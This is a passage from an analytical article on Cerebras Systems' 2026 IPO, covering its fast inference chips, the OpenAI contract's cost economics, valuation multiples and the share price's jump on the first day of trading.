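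They then turn to the hardware. A model has to read large amounts of stored data for every token it generates, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer. Cerebras keeps its memory on the same wafer as the processor and can produce thousands of tokens a second. OpenAI wanted that speed, and to meet its order Cerebras will have to ship about ten times as many machines by 2028 as it has ever shipped. If it does, its 2025 accounts will look like those of a much smaller company in a different business.

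This is good evidence that some customers pay heavily for speed, but weaker evidence about Cerebras's profits, because Anthropic's fast mode was another company's product and SemiAnalysis is an unusually keen customer. Xie and colleagues also describe the chip's limits. It holds 44 gigabytes of data, compared with 288 for one of Nvidia's current processors, and has slow connections to other wafers, so large models are expensive to run on it. Almost half of the about 432,000 coding-tool requests in their sample were too long for Cerebras's public service. They doubt that the small model OpenAI was then running on Cerebras machines was worth $10 billion, and they expect the deal to pay off only if small models become much more capable.

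Stratechery disagreed about how big the market for fast chips would be. It argued that speed matters when a person is waiting for an answer, but much less when software agents work alone, for example overnight. Such agents need a lot of memory, but it could be slower and cheaper. Stratechery expects them to become by far the largest market, leaving a useful but relatively small one for fast chips. The disagreement is about how much valuable AI work will still have a person waiting for it, which Cerebras's accounts cannot settle.

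The 2025 accounts give some indication of what it costs to serve the customers. Cerebras's future revenue is supposed to come mainly from its cloud, and the gross margin on cloud and other services fell sharply in 2025. That drop is the best available evidence on the cloud business, and a reader who skipped the 2025 figures because they described the old hardware business would have missed it.

Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one system and its supporting server cost $450,000. The wafer alone uses 25 kilowatts, and the system's power supplies can deliver about 40. If all 750 megawatts in OpenAI's order went to the machines, it would require between 19,000 and 30,000 of them, with parts costing between $8.5 billion and $13.5 billion. The contract is worth more than $20 billion, so it could still earn a gross profit. But even $8.5 billion is about 42% of the revenue, before other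 costs, so the company's target of a gross margin above 60% would be hard to reach. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because cooling would take some of the power and reduce the number of machines, and parts may become cheaper.

Burke cautioned the enthusiasts that signed contracts are promises, and that Cerebras had never run data centres on anything like this scale. If Cerebras delivers late or its machines perform badly, OpenAI can take control of the money it lent and demand immediate repayment. Even if customers want fast AI as much as Xie and colleagues believe, Cerebras could still fail to supply it at a profit.

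### How to value a company without steady profits

Investors often value a profitable company as a multiple of its earnings. That does not work when the earnings are negative or come from a one-time gain, so many instead use the price-to-sales ratio, which is the company's total value divided by its annual revenue.

Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems sets terms for $3.4 billion IPO* (2026) valued the company at $35.7 billion at the $120 midpoint of the price range. That valuation implies about 297.5 million shares and is 70 times 2025 revenue of $510 million.

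The Reuters story gave a maximum value of $26.62 billion for the same offering, even though it used the higher price of $125. That works out to only about 213 million shares. The $35.7 billion figure is fully diluted, so it also counts shares the company may have to issue. The diluted count is a better basis for valuing Cerebras because OpenAI and many employees will pay little for their shares. It may be slightly too high, since much of OpenAI's warrant depends on future deliveries.

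Private investors had valued Cerebras at $23 billion in February 2026, or 45 times 2025 revenue. Prices per share are safer to compare than valuations, which can use different share counts. Those investors paid about $89 a share, so the $120 midpoint three months later was roughly a third higher.

Burke estimated that Nvidia was trading at 20 to 25 times its revenue over the previous year. Nvidia was already highly profitable and still growing by more than 50% a year, so growth alone does not easily justify a multiple three times as high for Cerebras. Groq, another maker of fast inference chips, is closer to Cerebras in size. Asplund (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's side chip* that Nvidia paid 40 times Groq's projected 2025 revenue when it spent $20 billion on the company's technology and team in December 2025. But that price is a poor guide to what Groq's shares would have fetched on a stock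 exchange, because the revenue was a projection and Nvidia may have paid extra to keep a competitor's engineers and designs away from others.

A multiple of sales also doesn't reflect how much of its revenue a company keeps. Cerebras's gross profit in 2025 was $199.1 million, so $35.7 billion was about 179 times that.

Buyers who expect fast growth can divide the valuation by future revenue instead. Tom's Hardware reported that Cerebras expected to recognise 43% of its $24.6 billion in signed contracts during 2028 and 2029, or about $5.3 billion a year. The $35.7 billion valuation is just under seven times that. This multiple looks far more reasonable than 70, but it depends on Cerebras building everything on time and OpenAI continuing to buy.

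IPO Candy also estimated Cerebras's future profit. If things went very well, it projected, annual revenue would reach $2.5 billion in two or three years. An operating margin of 30%, which IPO Candy considered generous, would then give $750 million in profit. At a fully diluted value of about $36 billion, buyers would be paying roughly 50 times that profit, which IPO Candy found consistent with other AI chip stocks.

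The weak point is the delay, because a buyer who wanted to earn 10% a year over three years would need the company to be worth about $48 billion at the end, or 64 times the $750 million pre-tax profit. At $120 a share, that return would require both a very good result and investors still willing to pay a high multiple afterward. IPO Candy nevertheless considered $120 a decent anchor, but warned that an announcement from Nvidia could halve the share price.

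### From $115 to $311 in ten days

On 11 May, Cerebras raised its price range to $150–160 and the size of the offering from 28 million to 30 million shares (Cerebras, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A day later it was telling investors to expect a price above that range, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Guide IPO Pricing Above Range* (2026). It set the price at $185 on 13 May. Quartz (2026) reported orders for more than 20 times the shares on offer.

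The table shows the valuation at each price as a multiple of 2025 revenue. The 11 May valuation is an estimate based on the share count implied by the final price. Valuations from May onwards are fully diluted, while the February one may use a narrower share count.

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Value of the company | Multiple of 2025 revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February, private sale | about $89 | $23 billion | 45 |
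| 4 May, middle of first range | $120 | $35.7 billion | 70 |
| 11 May, middle of second range | $155 | about $47 billion | about 93 |
| 13 May, final price | $185 | $56.4 billion | 111 |
| 14 May, first trade | $350 | $106.75 billion | 209 |
| 14 May, close | $311.07 | $95 billion | 186 |

Futurum Group's *Cerebras’ $95B First Day Valuation Sizes Up the 2028 XPU Opportunity* values the company at $95 billion at its first-day closing price. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026) gives $67 billion at the same price, which is consistent with counting only existing shares. Comparing a valuation based on existing shares with a fully diluted one exaggerates the rise. The Next Web compared $26.6 billion with $56.4 billion and found that the valuation had more than doubled before trading began. On a fully diluted basis, it rose 58%, from $35.7 billion to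 $56.4 billion.

Cerebras's offer price rose between 4 May and 13 May, ending 54% above the middle of the first range. Its annual results did not change in that time, so new information about 2025 profits cannot explain the increase. The Next Web credited the OpenAI deal with attracting enough orders, which is plausible, but investors had known about the deal since January. Part of the increase probably came from the wider market. Stratechery said it would be hard to find a better time for a chip company to list, and an analyst quoted by Wang and colleagues described a race to complete offerings before SpaceX's very large one.

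At $185, buyers paid 134 times the reported profit of $1.38 per share, which suggests that few were relying on that profit. It is much harder to tell whether they understood where it came from, because an investor who had studied the G42 contract and dismissed the gain could have paid the same price as one who had seen only a headline about a turnaround. Others may have cared about neither the contract nor the turnaround. IPO Candy expected individual investors to dominate trading and described the prevailing plan as owning the stock to "see how high it goes".

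Even the demand for shares is hard to interpret. Investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction, so orders for 20 times the supply do not mean that the market would have bought 600 million shares at $185. The 30 million shares on sale were about 14% of the shares outstanding after the offering, so a fairly small group of buyers set the price that commentators then applied to the whole company.

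Keating reports that 32.67 million shares changed hands on the first day, more than Cerebras had sold. The price reached $386.34 before falling to $311.07 at the close. That fall reduced the fully diluted value by about $23 billion, as much as private investors had valued the whole company at in February. Anyone who had bought at $185 was still up 68%.

A first-day gain like this can disappear. Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy* reports that the design software company Figma had a similarly popular listing less than a year earlier, and that its shares had since lost more than 80% of their value.
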